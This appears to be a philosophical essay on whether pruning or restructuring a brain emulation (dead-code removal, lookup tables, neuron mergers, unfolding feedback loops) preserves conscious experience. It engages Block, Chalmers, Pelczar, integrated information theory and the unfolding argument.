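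The philosopher Derek Shiller has devised a case that further challenges the view that unused responses matter, and *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* examines it at length. Someone stands beside a bomb that has a high chance of exploding at every millisecond but, by luck, never does. Whatever state the bystander's brain is in, it is very likely to be vaporized next, so the bomb has replaced nearly all the transitions the brain was likely to make. Yet the bystander seems to be conscious the whole time. In a second version, tiny bombs sit inside the brain at the synapses, so the case can't be dismissed by saying that only a brain's internal makeup matters.

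Shiller's bombs don't delete anything, however. A glass packed in foam won't break if someone drops it, but most people would still call it fragile. A functionalist can say that the bystander likewise keeps every normal response and only risks never using it. Shiller doubts that there is always a fact about whether something has removed a disposition or only prevented it from showing. An engineer who erases a branch has clearly removed the disposition, so we learn less about deletion from the bystander than from Maudlin's rusting chains.

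Shiller's case might lead someone to tie experience to manifest causal relations, meaning what actually causes what in a system. *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* favors this view as a way to distinguish a working computer from a wall without giving weight to responses that never occur. The view fits theories that base consciousness on attention or on feedback within the brain, but it fits less well with some versions of global workspace theory, on which a state may be conscious because many other processes *could* use it.

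An engineer can delete a branch in more than one way. Suppose a program has the rule "if the signal is red, go to step 5; otherwise go to step 9." She might delete step 9 and change the rule to "if the signal is red, go to step 5; otherwise stop." The red signal would still cause the program to move to step 5. Or she might shorten the rule to "go to step 5", and then the signal would no longer cause anything. If manifest causes are what matter, deleting step 9 is harmless, but removing the test may not be.

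Bishop's argument blurs the difference between deleting an unused branch and deleting the test that selects it. He says that each deletion removes only a sequence of states that the robot never enters. But turning the robot into clockwork also requires removing the tests, which the robot does perform. His premise that unexecuted code can't affect experience supports deleting step 9 but doesn't apply to the test. A robot that still performs every test is very different from a rock, because the red square still affects it. As Chalmers points out, this robot would have few beliefs, because it would halt at any unexpected question. It is harder to say whether it would still see red, and neither the introspective accuracy premise nor Bishop's argument about rocks settles the question.

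### Branches that no input can reach

An engineer rarely knows every input an emulation will receive. If she knows its exact course in advance, she has usually run it already, and running it again will tell her nothing new. An ordinary compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a processor, can delete code more safely without this knowledge. It often removes code that could never run on any input, a process called dead-code elimination. Suppose one line of an emulation keeps a simulated neuron's voltage below 60 millivolts, and the next line runs only if the voltage exceeds 200. The compiler can delete the second line because the first ensures that the voltage never gets that high.

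Turing's wheel would have a dead branch if its table included a fourth position, q4, that no transition led to. Deleting the row for q4 would change nothing for a wheel that starts at q1, q2 or q3, however often someone uses the brake. Deleting the transitions for "brake on" is safe only while the brake stays off.

Chalmers's objection to Bishop doesn't apply to dead code. The emulation would still respond to any question or event as it would have before, so the deletion gives no reason to think that it has lost any beliefs. Its internal states also follow the same course as before for every possible input, which is a much closer match than identical outputs alone. Bishop and Maudlin would expect no loss of experience either, since the deleted code was idle, so people who disagree completely about clockwork robots can agree on this edit.

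Even dead-code elimination changes functional organization as Chalmers defines it, because a full description of that organization includes what the wheel would do from state q4. A hardware fault could put a real machine into such a state. But anyone who thinks the deletion affects experience must also think that an emulation's headache depends on how it would respond to a fault that never occurs.

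No general method can determine for every program whether a given line could ever run, so a compiler deletes only the code it can prove is dead. What counts as dead also depends on where the program's inputs come from. If an emulation lives in a virtual world where nothing is ever hotter than 30 degrees, its responses to burns may be unreachable as long as it stays there. Deleting them still removes real responses from the emulation, and they will be missing if someone later connects it to a robot body in a kitchen.

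The most likely mistake is to delete branches that merely haven't run yet. Suppose an emulation has 1,000 rarely used branches and needs each one on average once every 10,000 hours. In a 1,000-hour test, about 905 of them would never run. If an engineer deleted them, the emulation would need a missing branch about once every 11 hours. She could avoid this by moving the branches to slower, cheaper storage and keeping the checks that call them. The emulation would then give the same responses, though some would come late, and its ordinary thinking would follow the same steps as before.

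## Replacing a circuit with a simpler one that gives the same outputs

Removing dead code leaves every working step of an emulation in place. To save more computation, an engineer has to change some of those working steps, and the cautious way is to change the inside of one circuit at a time. She replaces the circuit with a simpler one that sends out the same signals at the same moments for every possible input. The rest of the emulation then receives the same signals as before and runs unchanged.

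A very small circuit shows what such a replacement does to functional organization. Exclusive-or is a function of two binary inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A designer can build it from three logic gates. An OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1, a NAND gate gives 1 unless both are, and an AND gate combines the two results:

| First input | Second input | OR gate | NAND gate | AND gate (output) |
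|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer could replace the gates with a small memory that stores only the inputs and output of each row of the circuit's truth table. The memory finds the row that matches the present inputs and sends out the stored digit after a short delay, so that the digit doesn't arrive early. There are only four possible combinations of inputs, so she can check them all.

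The organization is different, however. In the original, the AND gate responds to two other gates. If a fault forced the OR gate to 1 while both inputs were 0, the circuit would output 1. A full description of the circuit's organization includes that fact, but nothing in the memory corresponds to it. The two versions are therefore not isomorphs at the level of gates, and Chalmers's principle doesn't apply to the replacement. If we count the whole circuit as a single part, they are isomorphs and the principle applies.

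### Which grain counts

For pruning, a great deal depends on Chalmers's passing remark that a level coarser than neurons might be fine enough for his principle.

Suppose one simulated neuron sends signals only to a second, which receives signals from nowhere else. An engineer merges them into a single unit that sends the same signals the second neuron would have sent. The unit needs fewer calculations than the pair did, and nothing changes for any other neuron.

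If the parts have to be neurons, the principle covers any exact replacement of what goes on inside a neuron, but not the merger. This doesn't imply that the merger changes experience, because the principle gives only a sufficient condition for the same experience. But it is hard to explain why neurons should be special. A neuron is a unit because it is a cell with a membrane around it, and Chalmers holds that biological facts of this kind matter only indirectly. An emulation has no membranes, only blocks of code that its programmers have assigned to particular neurons. If an engineer may skip the steps inside a block, it is unclear why she may not skip similar steps that cross from one block to the next.

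If the principle applies at any grain that determines behavior, it covers the merger and the memory that replaces the exclusive-or gates. It also covers every further merger. An engineer who repeatedly merges neighboring units in pairs would reduce 86 billion neurons to 43 billion units in the first round and to a single unit after 37 rounds. After each round, a description of the remaining units would still determine everything the emulation would do. The principle would therefore imply that the last unit, which has no separate parts, has the experiences of the original brain. This is input-output functionalism, which Chalmers rejects.

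An intermediate position would require enough detail to preserve the subject's judgments about its own experience and the way they come about, since the fading and dancing qualia arguments both depend on the subject keeping those judgments. This would probably permit merging the two neurons, since few people think that a judgment depends on having a relay. It would exclude a brain with only one part. Deciding most of the cases in between would require a theory of what a judgment consists of, and functionalists don't agree on one. Some theories of consciousness would be stricter. For example, integrated information theory ties consciousness to the causal structure of a network, so under that theory even the exclusive-or replacement might make a difference.

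### A machine with every answer written down

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives the best-known example of a system with the right outputs and very little inside. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep that party's answers consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When an interrogator types a sentence, a machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine searches only the conversations that begin with those three sentences.

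Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster." If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his brilliant play shows nothing about his own ability.

The example extends beyond typing. Human senses can distinguish only finitely many patterns, and Block argues that even if they could distinguish infinitely many, an intelligent being could have senses as limited as a film camera's. The number of possible sequences of sensory input in a lifetime is then finite, so the programmers could list a response to each and install the list in a robot. This robot, which philosophers call Blockhead, would behave like a person in every possible situation.

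Block claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent behavior involves no intelligence. He doesn't require a mind to process information as ours do. If we met Martians who traded with us and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychological mechanisms were quite different from ours. A replacement circuit is therefore not suspect merely because it works in an unfamiliar way.

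But he also denies intelligence to a computer that reproduces a philosopher's behavior by calculating the path of every particle in the philosopher's body. In his view, the computer calculates particle paths and doesn't do philosophy. Anyone who agrees will probably doubt that an emulation has a mind even before an engineer prunes it. People who expect an emulation to be conscious need a reason to exclude Blockhead that doesn't also exclude the emulation.

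Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007), in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, identify a defect in how Blockhead's later states depend on its earlier ones. What a person thinks on Tuesday depends on what she thought on Monday and what has happened to her since. In Blockhead's lookup table, the entry that will govern Tuesday's responses already exists on Monday, and Monday's events only determine which entry becomes active. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that refers the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The first recipe determines which recipe the cook turns to next, but not what that recipe contains. An emulation that calculates each state from the one before doesn't have this defect.

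*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behavior rather than its inner workings. That argument is hard to extend to an exact replacement for a particular brain, because the replacement would behave exactly as the person does.

### Blocky and the workbook

*A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* (Pelczar 2026; posted in May 2026, then forthcoming in *Synthese*) defends input-output functionalism with a new version of the dancing qualia argument. Pelczar distinguishes the neurons that receive signals from the body, the neurons that send signals to it, and the internal wiring between them. Most functionalists think the internal wiring matters to the mind, but Pelczar thinks it matters only because of how it makes outputs depend on inputs.

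His lookup table is a workbook of numbered spreadsheets, each with three columns. A computer finds the current input in the first column, sends the signal listed beside it in the second, then opens the sheet whose number appears in the third. The system needs many sheets because with only one it would always respond to the same input in the same way and could never learn.

Pelczar supposes that a man called Blocky has a brain exactly like yours, except that a workbook replaces his visual cortex. It sends the rest of his brain the same signals that your visual cortex would send. A switch can exchange the two, so that the workbook serves your brain and your visual cortex serves his. Somewhat simplified, the argument runs:

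1. Suppose that the laws of nature allow Blocky's visual experience to change when someone flips the switch.
2. They don't allow his beliefs to change.
3. If his experience can change when his beliefs can't, he can wrongly believe that his experience has stayed the same.
4. So he can be wrong in this way.
5. But the laws of nature don't allow such a mistake.
6. So the supposition is false, and flipping the switch can't change his visual experience.
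7. If it can't, no two beings whose brains have the same input-output properties can differ in their visual experience.
8. So beings with the same input-output properties have the same visual experience.

Step 7 depends on the first flip, which gives Blocky your natural visual cortex. His brain is now a physical duplicate of yours as it was before the flip, so he presumably sees what you saw. If the flip didn't change his experience, he was already seeing the same thing when he had the workbook.

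Pelczar thinks that similar arguments work for other kinds of experience, including pain. He concludes that if Blockhead existed, it would have the same experiences as an ordinary human, even with only a workbook for a brain. He claims that experience depends on inputs and outputs by a law of nature, not that it is nothing more than them. If he is right, an engineer may replace any circuit, or the whole emulation, with anything that has exactly the same outputs.

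### Could Blocky's beliefs change?

The argument depends on steps 2 and 5, as Pelczar acknowledges. Step 5 is a version of the introspective accuracy premise, and the objections to that premise apply here too. Step 2 needs a new defense. Chalmers could say that his silicon circuit could not introduce new beliefs because the organization of the whole brain stayed the same, but the workbook changes that organization.

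One defense doesn't require any particular theory of belief. Outside the visual cortex, Blocky's brain is ordinary tissue receiving its usual signals. If that tissue forms his beliefs about what he sees, those beliefs stay the same no matter what has replaced the visual cortex.

In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff applies this reasoning to a surgeon who secretly replaces the left half of someone's visual cortex with a gadget of wires and transistors that has the same effects on the rest of the brain. If the gadget changed the person's experience, he would be like Bob in front of the red wall, because the two halves of his visual field would look different but he would think they looked alike. Zuboff considers this absurd. Memory plays no part in this case or in Bob's. Blocky, however, has to remember how things looked before the flip, and the workbook may have taken over some of his visual memory.

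But this defense depends only on which signals reach the rest of the brain, not on how they arise. The shrinking brain that Mallah described also receives the right signals, and it still believes that it sees after someone has removed its visual system. Anyone who uses the defense for a workbook has to explain why the same defense wouldn't show that a recording can see if it happens to supply the right signals. The obvious answer is that the workbook would also respond correctly to other scenes, but untouched tissue keeping its beliefs doesn't explain why those other responses should matter.

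Pelczar relies on a stronger claim, that beliefs *are* input-output properties of a brain. Step 2 then follows because the flip doesn't change those properties. His first argument for the claim starts from the everyday idea that beliefs are what typically causes the behavior we take as evidence of belief. He says the direct cause of that behavior is the way a brain's outputs depend on its inputs, so our beliefs are facts about this dependence. His second argument is that natural selection favored brains mainly because they think, and also mainly because they make bodies behave in advantageous ways. Apart from secondary matters such as energy use, internal wiring affected selection only through its effects on outputs. Pelczar infers that thinking consists in having the right input-output properties.

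Both arguments assume that to believe something is to perform a certain function, by whatever means. An animal, for example, can keep warm with fur or with fat. Natural selection may have favored fur because it keeps animals warm, but having fur is still not the same as keeping warm. Most functionalists would say that a belief has to interact with other beliefs and desires in the right way, not merely lead to the right movements. Pelczar grants that his arguments leave room for this view but thinks its defenders haven't given a good reason for it.

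He replies to Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson that which sheet is open *does* depend on earlier sheets and inputs. He also thinks it doesn't matter that someone wrote the sheets beforehand. He imagines a demon who writes down, before a person's birth, every state that the person's brain could be in, and then moves the brain from state to state by following the notebook. In his view, the person would still think. That seems right, but the person's brain still has billions of neurons, each of which can affect which page the demon turns to, while the workbook has only a sheet number. So the example shows that writing the states down in advance doesn't prevent thought, but not that a mind can exist without the parts.

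Reasoning raises the same problem. Suppose someone hears a rooster and believes that it is crowing. They also believe that if it is crowing, the sun is about to rise, so they infer that the sun is about to rise. Pelczar says this counts as an inference because the third belief depends on the other two, and that Blockhead's input-output states depend on one another in the same way. But in the workbook, holding both premises just means that one particular sheet is open, and drawing the conclusion means that the computer opens the sheet listed next. The workbook has no separate state for each premise, so nothing in it combines the two.

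#### When a belief comes loose

Pelczar tests his theory on a case in which the internal wiring changes and the outputs don't. Part of a woman's brain is in one state whenever she believes a certain statement and in another whenever she believes its opposite. A surgeon flips that part into the other state and simultaneously changes its connections, so that the flip affects nothing else. Pelczar says that her belief stays the same. He compares the part to a rod that produces an electric field by turning a magnet. Once the rod has come loose, turning it no longer produces a field.

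Even if the woman concluded from introspection that her belief had changed, he wouldn't trust that conclusion. Introspection might work by checking an accessible part of the brain that normally accompanies a belief. It would then mislead her, just as a dashboard gauge gives a driver a false reading when the thermometer has come loose from the engine.

This is a plausible account of how someone could be wrong about her own beliefs, but it makes step 5 harder to defend. If introspection can misread a belief because it checks something that normally accompanies the belief, it might misread an experience for the same reason. Schwitzgebel's introspection module works this way, since it keeps reporting red because it keeps getting the usual signal. Pelczar answers that we couldn't miss a sudden and dramatic change in our experience, and he suggests that we are at least as certain that our colors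 aren't dancing now as we are that *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>. Most people probably are, but that certainty also comes from introspection, and he doesn't explain why introspection should be so much more reliable about experiences than about beliefs.

### From one region to a whole brain

Suppose step 2 holds for Blocky because the rest of his brain is untouched. An engineer could then also replace his hearing, smell and pain regions with workbooks, and the same argument would apply each time. Eventually she would reach the regions that form judgments about experience. Once she replaces those, no untouched tissue guarantees that he still judges anything. His outputs stay the same, but Pelczar and his opponents disagree about whether his judgments do.

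Someone who thinks a workbook has no beliefs can say that experience and judgment disappear together, as Chalmers said about Bishop's robot. The introspective accuracy premise allows this. The argument can get from Blocky to Blockhead only with Pelczar's theory of belief, and anyone who accepts that theory has already given up the main objection to saying that Blockhead has a mind.

Replacing each of a brain's ten regions with its own workbook produces ten workbooks that still exchange signals, not Blockhead. Zuboff reaches this point by extending his argument chunk by chunk to a whole brain. He concludes that the mind depends on the causal pattern among a brain's parts, whatever those parts contain. Building Blockhead also requires merging the ten workbooks into one, which eliminates the signals between them. The switch argument might cover the first merger, because the other eight workbooks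 would receive the same signals as before, but it can't cover the last, which leaves no other part of the brain whose beliefs could stay the same.

Mergers could also, in principle, turn a person into a lookup table by small steps without changing behavior, which Chalmers doubted was possible. One could start with a table for each neuron and keep merging two tables at a time until only one was left. Chalmers can still reply that the systems along the way need not share the person's judgments, but he then has to say that a person could gradually lose her beliefs while remaining ready to answer every possible question as she always would have. Such a loss is easier to accept in Bishop's robot, where the deletions removed possible answers along with beliefs. Chalmers's best response is that the mergers destroy the relations among her thoughts, while swapping neurons for chips doesn't. That is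 reasonable, but he would still need to explain which relations a belief requires.

Chalmers takes a perfect actor to show that matching behavior doesn't guarantee matching judgments. Pelczar discusses a similar case, in which your brain controls a body just like the film star Jackie Chan's through devices that translate the signals in both directions. Together, your brain and the devices have the same inputs and outputs as Chan's brain. Pelczar says that this system contains two minds, yours and one just like Chan's, and that your brain serves as internal wiring for the second. By the same reasoning, someone who perfectly acted the part of another person would create a mind just like that person's alongside his own. An engineer who replaced a circuit with a very sophisticated one could then be adding a mind to the emulation.

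### Why exact tables save nothing

A table is the easiest replacement to describe, but it is a hopeless way to save money on any circuit with more than a few inputs. With *n* binary inputs, an exact table needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows, because each further input doubles the number of combinations:

| Binary inputs | Rows in an exact table |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> |

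At one bit of output per row, the table for 30 inputs takes up about 134 megabytes. The table for 300 inputs would have about 20 billion rows for every atom in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

A circuit can often produce the same outputs with far fewer gates than a lookup table needs rows. Suppose a circuit has to report whether an odd number of its inputs are 1. An engineer can build it by chaining exclusive-ors together, each made from three gates. For 30 inputs, this takes 29 exclusive-ors, or 87 gates, compared with about a billion rows in the table. For 300 inputs, it takes 299 exclusive-ors, or 897 gates, compared with about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> rows.

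Memory makes tables even larger. If a circuit's output depends on its inputs over the last ten ticks, a table for 30 inputs must cover 300. Giving each neuron its own table wouldn't help either. A neuron in the cortex typically receives signals from thousands of others, and even 1,000 on-or-off inputs at a single moment would require about 10<sup>301</sup> rows. The fading qualia argument would justify replacing such a neuron with an exact table, but nobody could build one.

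Block estimates that his conversation machine would have to store 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, assuming 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour. He argues that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because it is a counterexample to a claim about what intelligence is. Pelczar can't say quite the same, since his argument concerns what the laws of nature allow, and he accepts that a Blockhead's brain would need more resources than the universe contains. Blocky's workbook would also be far too large, because each human eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibers. But Pelczar's argument doesn't depend on spreadsheets, because any circuit with the right outputs and a different internal structure could replace the workbook. He considers artificial neural networks the more interesting case.

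Simplifications that save money exploit regularities in what a circuit does. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 if A and B are both 1, or if A is 1 and B is 0. Built directly, it needs two AND gates, an OR gate and a NOT gate, which swaps 1 and 0. But its output always equals A, so a single wire can replace it. Larger circuits contain less obvious redundancies, and an engineer can sometimes prove, without testing every input, that a smaller network of gates always gives the same output.

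The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that the task of intelligence was to avoid exponentially growing searches, such as a search through Blockhead's table. Block answers that anyone who makes this a condition of intelligence has already conceded his point that internal processing matters. Pelczar answers that an inefficient mind is still a mind, and that our own brains are probably not as efficient as possible. Neither answer gives a reason to distrust an efficient replacement. People find it hard to credit Blockhead with a mind because its programmers worked out every response beforehand, whereas a small network of gates still has to compute its own responses. But the network may lack some intermediate step that the original circuit went through. This leaves the parts of the emulation that judge working as before if the circuit only prepares signals for them, but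 if the circuit does some of the judging itself, we can't tell from its outputs whether the missing step was part of the judgment.

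## Rewriting feedback loops as one-way computation

Many circuits that an engineer might want to simplify are feedback loops. The brain's visual areas, for example, send signals on to other areas and receive signals back from them. If a loop runs for a known number of steps, an engineer can *unfold* it into a series of layers that only pass signals forward. The layers give the same outputs as the loop for every input of that length. Some theories of consciousness nevertheless imply that unfolding would remove any experience the loop produced.

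Kanai and Ma use a small loop to illustrate this in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. It has two units, *x* and *y*, which can each be 0 or 1. At every step, *x* takes the value *y* had one step earlier, while *y* takes the exclusive-or of *x*'s earlier value and an input from outside. The output is *x*. If both units start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 1 and 0, three steps go like this:

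| Step | *x* (output) | *y* | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | |

To unfold the loop, an engineer builds a separate unit for each of the eight values of *x* and *y*. The two units for step 0 send signals to the two for step 1, and so on, with no unit used twice. The loop needs two units and a place for the current input, while the unfolded version needs eight units and three places for inputs. In general, *N* units running for *T* steps unfold into *N*(*T* + 1) units. If an emulation updated 86 billion neurons every millisecond, unfolding a single second would take about 86 trillion units, and the emulation would stop when it ran out of layers.

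Unfolding therefore seldom saves anything by itself. Both versions of the small loop make the same six updates, and the unfolded one takes up more space. But writing out the steps can reveal shortcuts. The output at step 3 always equals the exclusive-or of *y*'s starting value and the input at step 1, so an engineer who needs only that output can calculate it directly and remove everything in between. Although networks without feedback usually need many more neurons, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) note in *The Unfolding Argument* that image recognition is an exception, so engineers might be tempted to start with an emulation's visual areas.

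The loop and its unfolded version are not isomorphic at the level of units. To hold *y* at 1 throughout a run, an experimenter has to fix one unit in the loop but four in the unfolded version. Chalmers's principle therefore doesn't apply. But unfolding without shortcuts preserves much more than a lookup table does, because each value depends on the same earlier values by the same rule, whatever the input. If a person draws a conclusion from two beliefs, the unfolded brain has separate units for the two beliefs, and both contribute to the conclusion.

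Unfolding a feedback loop removes the persistence of the parts, and it is hard to see why that would matter to consciousness. Suppose surgeons could replace every neuron in a brain with a fresh duplicate every millisecond, each already in the right state. No part would then last longer than one step, yet few people who accept gradual replacement would expect the brain to lose consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness requires feedback can answer that the surgeons keep putting new parts into the same loop, whereas the unfolded brain has no loop.

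### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, gives the most precise reason to think that loops matter. As Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, it starts from features that every experience is supposed to have: it exists for its own subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite borders and has a structure. According to the theory, the physical basis of an experience must have matching features, described in terms of cause and effect, so a conscious system must affect itself and must do so as a whole.

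The quantity φ measures how far a set of units meets this requirement. Roughly, it is how much of the information the set's present state gives about its own previous and next states is lost when one divides the set into parts and ignores the influences between them, using the division that loses the least. If some group of units never affects the rest, separating that group loses nothing, so φ is zero. In the small loop, *x* and *y* affect each other, but in the unfolded version, later units never affect earlier ones. Every set of units in the unfolded version therefore has a φ of zero, and the theory assigns that version no consciousness.

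Where sets of units overlap, the theory counts only the set with the highest φ as conscious and calls it a complex. A second quantity, Φ, adds up the causes and effects that groups of units have within the complex, along with the ways these overlap. Φ corresponds to the amount of consciousness, and the pattern of causes and effects corresponds to what the experience is like. An edit could therefore change experience even if it left every loop in place. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two small systems that compute the same function and have the same φ, but one has a richer structure and a higher Φ.

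On this theory, neurons that stay silent also count if they could have fired. Maudlin's untouched piece of metal could therefore make a difference, because it changes what a part of the machine can do. Deleting a branch that an emulation never takes could also matter, if the deletion changed what the hardware could do.

Marshall and colleagues cite the cerebellum as evidence for the theory. It has more neurons than the cortex but contributes little or nothing to experience, which fits the theory because cerebellar circuits are modular and mostly pass signals one way. They also cite a clinical test inspired by the theory, in which doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the response is. The test distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients well.

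But this evidence doesn't favor integrated information over simpler ideas about feedback. In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) invents a deliberately trivial rival theory that measures how much information travels in loops, and shows that it makes the same prediction about the cerebellum. Cerullo also points out that a plain grid of exclusive-or gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ if it is large enough. Tononi accepts this result but denies that it counts against integrated information theory. Anyone who finds a conscious grid absurd will have less confidence in the theory's implications for emulations.

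### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues argue that no experiment could support the claim that a loop is conscious and its unfolded version isn't. Their argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, based on what subjects report.
2. For any network with feedback, there are networks without feedback that have the same input-output function, and the reverse is also true.
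3. No experiment can distinguish two such networks unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists can't assume in advance that particular internal workings indicate consciousness, because the link between the two is what they are trying to discover.

Integrated information theory is false if the unfolded network is conscious. Its defenders can deny that the network is conscious, but no evidence could support that denial, and Doerig and colleagues conclude that making it puts the theory outside science. The same dilemma applies to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, which holds that a visual experience occurs when later brain areas send signals back to earlier ones.

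For example, a surgeon might replace the parts of a patient's brain that process sound with an implant that has no feedback. The implant sends the rest of the brain the same signals as before, so the patient still says she enjoys the sound of rain, and she gets the same results in every hearing test. Doerig and colleagues describe the reverse change, which inserts a loop into a one-way network and then cancels the loop's effect on the output. According to integrated information theory, such a network could report seeing a cat while it experienced the smell of ham.

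This argument concerns what science can test, and an untestable claim may still be true. An engineer who unfolds part of an emulation wants to know whether the experience survives. The argument about the workbook that replaced Blocky's visual cortex is more useful for that question, and it also applies to the implant. The patient would still judge that she hears rain, so by the introspective accuracy premise she does hear it. The argument is somewhat stronger for the implant because the implant, unlike the workbook, still computes its answers.

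### Replies from defenders of causal structure

Defenders reply that the theory isn't circular, because each person knows directly that they are conscious and that their experience is a unified whole, regardless of what anyone else can measure. The theory derives its physical requirements from such facts, and researchers test those requirements on healthy adults. Defenders argue that success in these tests justifies applying the theory to cases where reports can't settle whether consciousness is present, since scientists often accept what a well-tested theory implies about things they can't observe.

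Tests on healthy adults can't separate causal structure from function. Doerig and colleagues suggest that waking brains have a high φ because feedback lets a small organ process a lot of information efficiently. The clinical test would then succeed even if consciousness depended entirely on function. So the case for denying experience to an unfolded brain depends mostly on the disputed inference from "experience is unified" to "its physical basis must have feedback".

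Kanai and Ma challenge the argument differently. The loop and its unfolded version match only at their inputs and outputs, and an experimenter who could hold individual units fixed would soon find a difference. In their view, the unfolding argument therefore counts against input-output functionalism and theories based only on what a system actually does, but not against theories based on how its parts would respond to interference. This establishes a real physical difference between the two systems, but not that the difference affects experience, which Kanai and Ma leave open.

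Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extend the problem to most theories of consciousness. Let *o* be all the data from an experiment. A theory uses the internal measurements in *o* to predict a range of possible experiences, *pred*(*o*). The experimenter uses the subject's reports to infer an experience, *inf*(*o*). If *inf*(*o*) falls outside *pred*(*o*), the experiment falsifies the theory. If the subject is replaced with a system that gives the same reports but has different internal workings, the inference stays the same, but the prediction may change and conflict with it.

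Kleiner and Hoel show that if predictions and inferences are independent, some possible system falsifies any theory that makes even minimally informative predictions. If predictions depend strictly on reports, the two can never disagree, so nothing could falsify the theory. They conclude that scientists may have to rethink how they test theories of consciousness. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replies that a broad class of functionalist theories escapes this argument because they have no suitable substitutes.

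Pruning would produce many such substitutes, since each edited emulation gives the same reports as the one before but works differently inside. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) argues that the dilemma has more force for language models than for humans, partly because engineers can build close substitutes for a language model, while any available replacement for a human brain would differ from it far more. By that standard, an emulation resembles a language model more than a brain. Its operator could compare hundreds of versions without learning which theory was right.

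### A computer that simulates four units

Integrated information theory has a more drastic implication for emulations than any that involves unfolding. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied the theory to a computer that simulates another system. The target had four units that all belonged to one complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer had 117 units, including a clock, registers that held the four simulated states, and a stored program containing the target's rules. It needed eight updates to calculate each step, but otherwise it reproduced the target's sequence of states indefinitely.

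The computer as a whole had a φ of zero. It broke up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. Treating groups of components as larger units didn't help, because the groups that qualified didn't correspond to the simulated units, and the computer's bottlenecks still prevented a large complex from forming. The computer's causal structure stayed much the same when Findlay and colleagues chose a target with different rules, even though the target's own causal structure changed a great deal. Marshall and colleagues add that a larger computer of this design could simulate any target, including one that behaves like a person, and would still break up into small complexes.

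The program describes how the four units affect one another, but the physical components that run it affect one another in a different pattern. That is why Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, concluded that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) likewise notes that simulating feedback on a serial computer doesn't reproduce the cause-effect structure the theory requires. Chalmers disagrees because he thinks a single processor can preserve the brain's original causal pattern.

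If integrated information theory is right, a person loses their human-like experience when they move from the brain to an ordinary computer, and later edits to the program make little difference. Unfolding a feedback loop therefore ends experience when the loop is physical, but not when it is simulated. Anyone who wanted conscious emulations would have to focus on the chips rather than the program.

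Marshall and colleagues leave open whether *neuromorphic* chips, whose circuits are laid out more like a brain's, could support a large complex. If they could, pruning would become dangerous again, because an engineer who routed many connections through one shared channel to save power could split the complex into fragments without changing the outputs.

### How the theory can answer fading qualia

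The theory is compatible with some versions of gradual replacement. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would, under the theory, be conscious in the same sense as we are. So a defender of the theory may be able to agree with Chalmers about Robot if its chips are connected as the neurons were and have similar causal powers.

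Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, therefore changes the series so that tiny devices replace the neurons one at a time, but each device only passes signals to and from an outside computer that does the neuron's work. Once the computer has taken over two connected neurons, the connection between them also becomes part of the program. By the end, the person's brain is a digital simulation, and no one has noticed a change in behavior at any stage. Shanahan concludes that, according to integrated information theory, consciousness must gradually fade. Cerullo reaches a similar result with a version that sends the signals by radio to a program without feedback.

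The fading might not be gradual, because only the set of units with the highest φ is conscious, and a tiny change can alter which set that is. Suppose a large set scores 10 and a much smaller set inside it scores 9.9. If one more replacement lowers the large set's score to 9.8, the smaller set becomes the complex, and the experience may shrink abruptly. Cerullo mentions Schwitzgebel's example of a person who loses consciousness at once because a tiny organism has become part of the brain. Defenders who accept such jumps can reject Chalmers's claim that replacing one neuron never makes rich experience vanish, although most people will find the jumps hard to believe.

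Proponents of integrated information theory can't adopt Mogensen's suggestion that it could become indeterminate whether Joe is conscious, because the theory requires every experience to have definite borders and gives each system an exact Φ. So unless the experience disappears in a single jump, someone partway through Shanahan's series has a reduced experience and judges it to be complete.

Defenders could accept this and give up the premise that introspection is accurate. On their theory, experience depends on causal structure, while judgments and reports, insofar as they are functions, do not. Judgments and reports match experience in healthy people, but could no longer match it if surgeons changed a region's structure while preserving its signals. This position is consistent, but it fits awkwardly with a theory that begins from each person's certainty about their experience.

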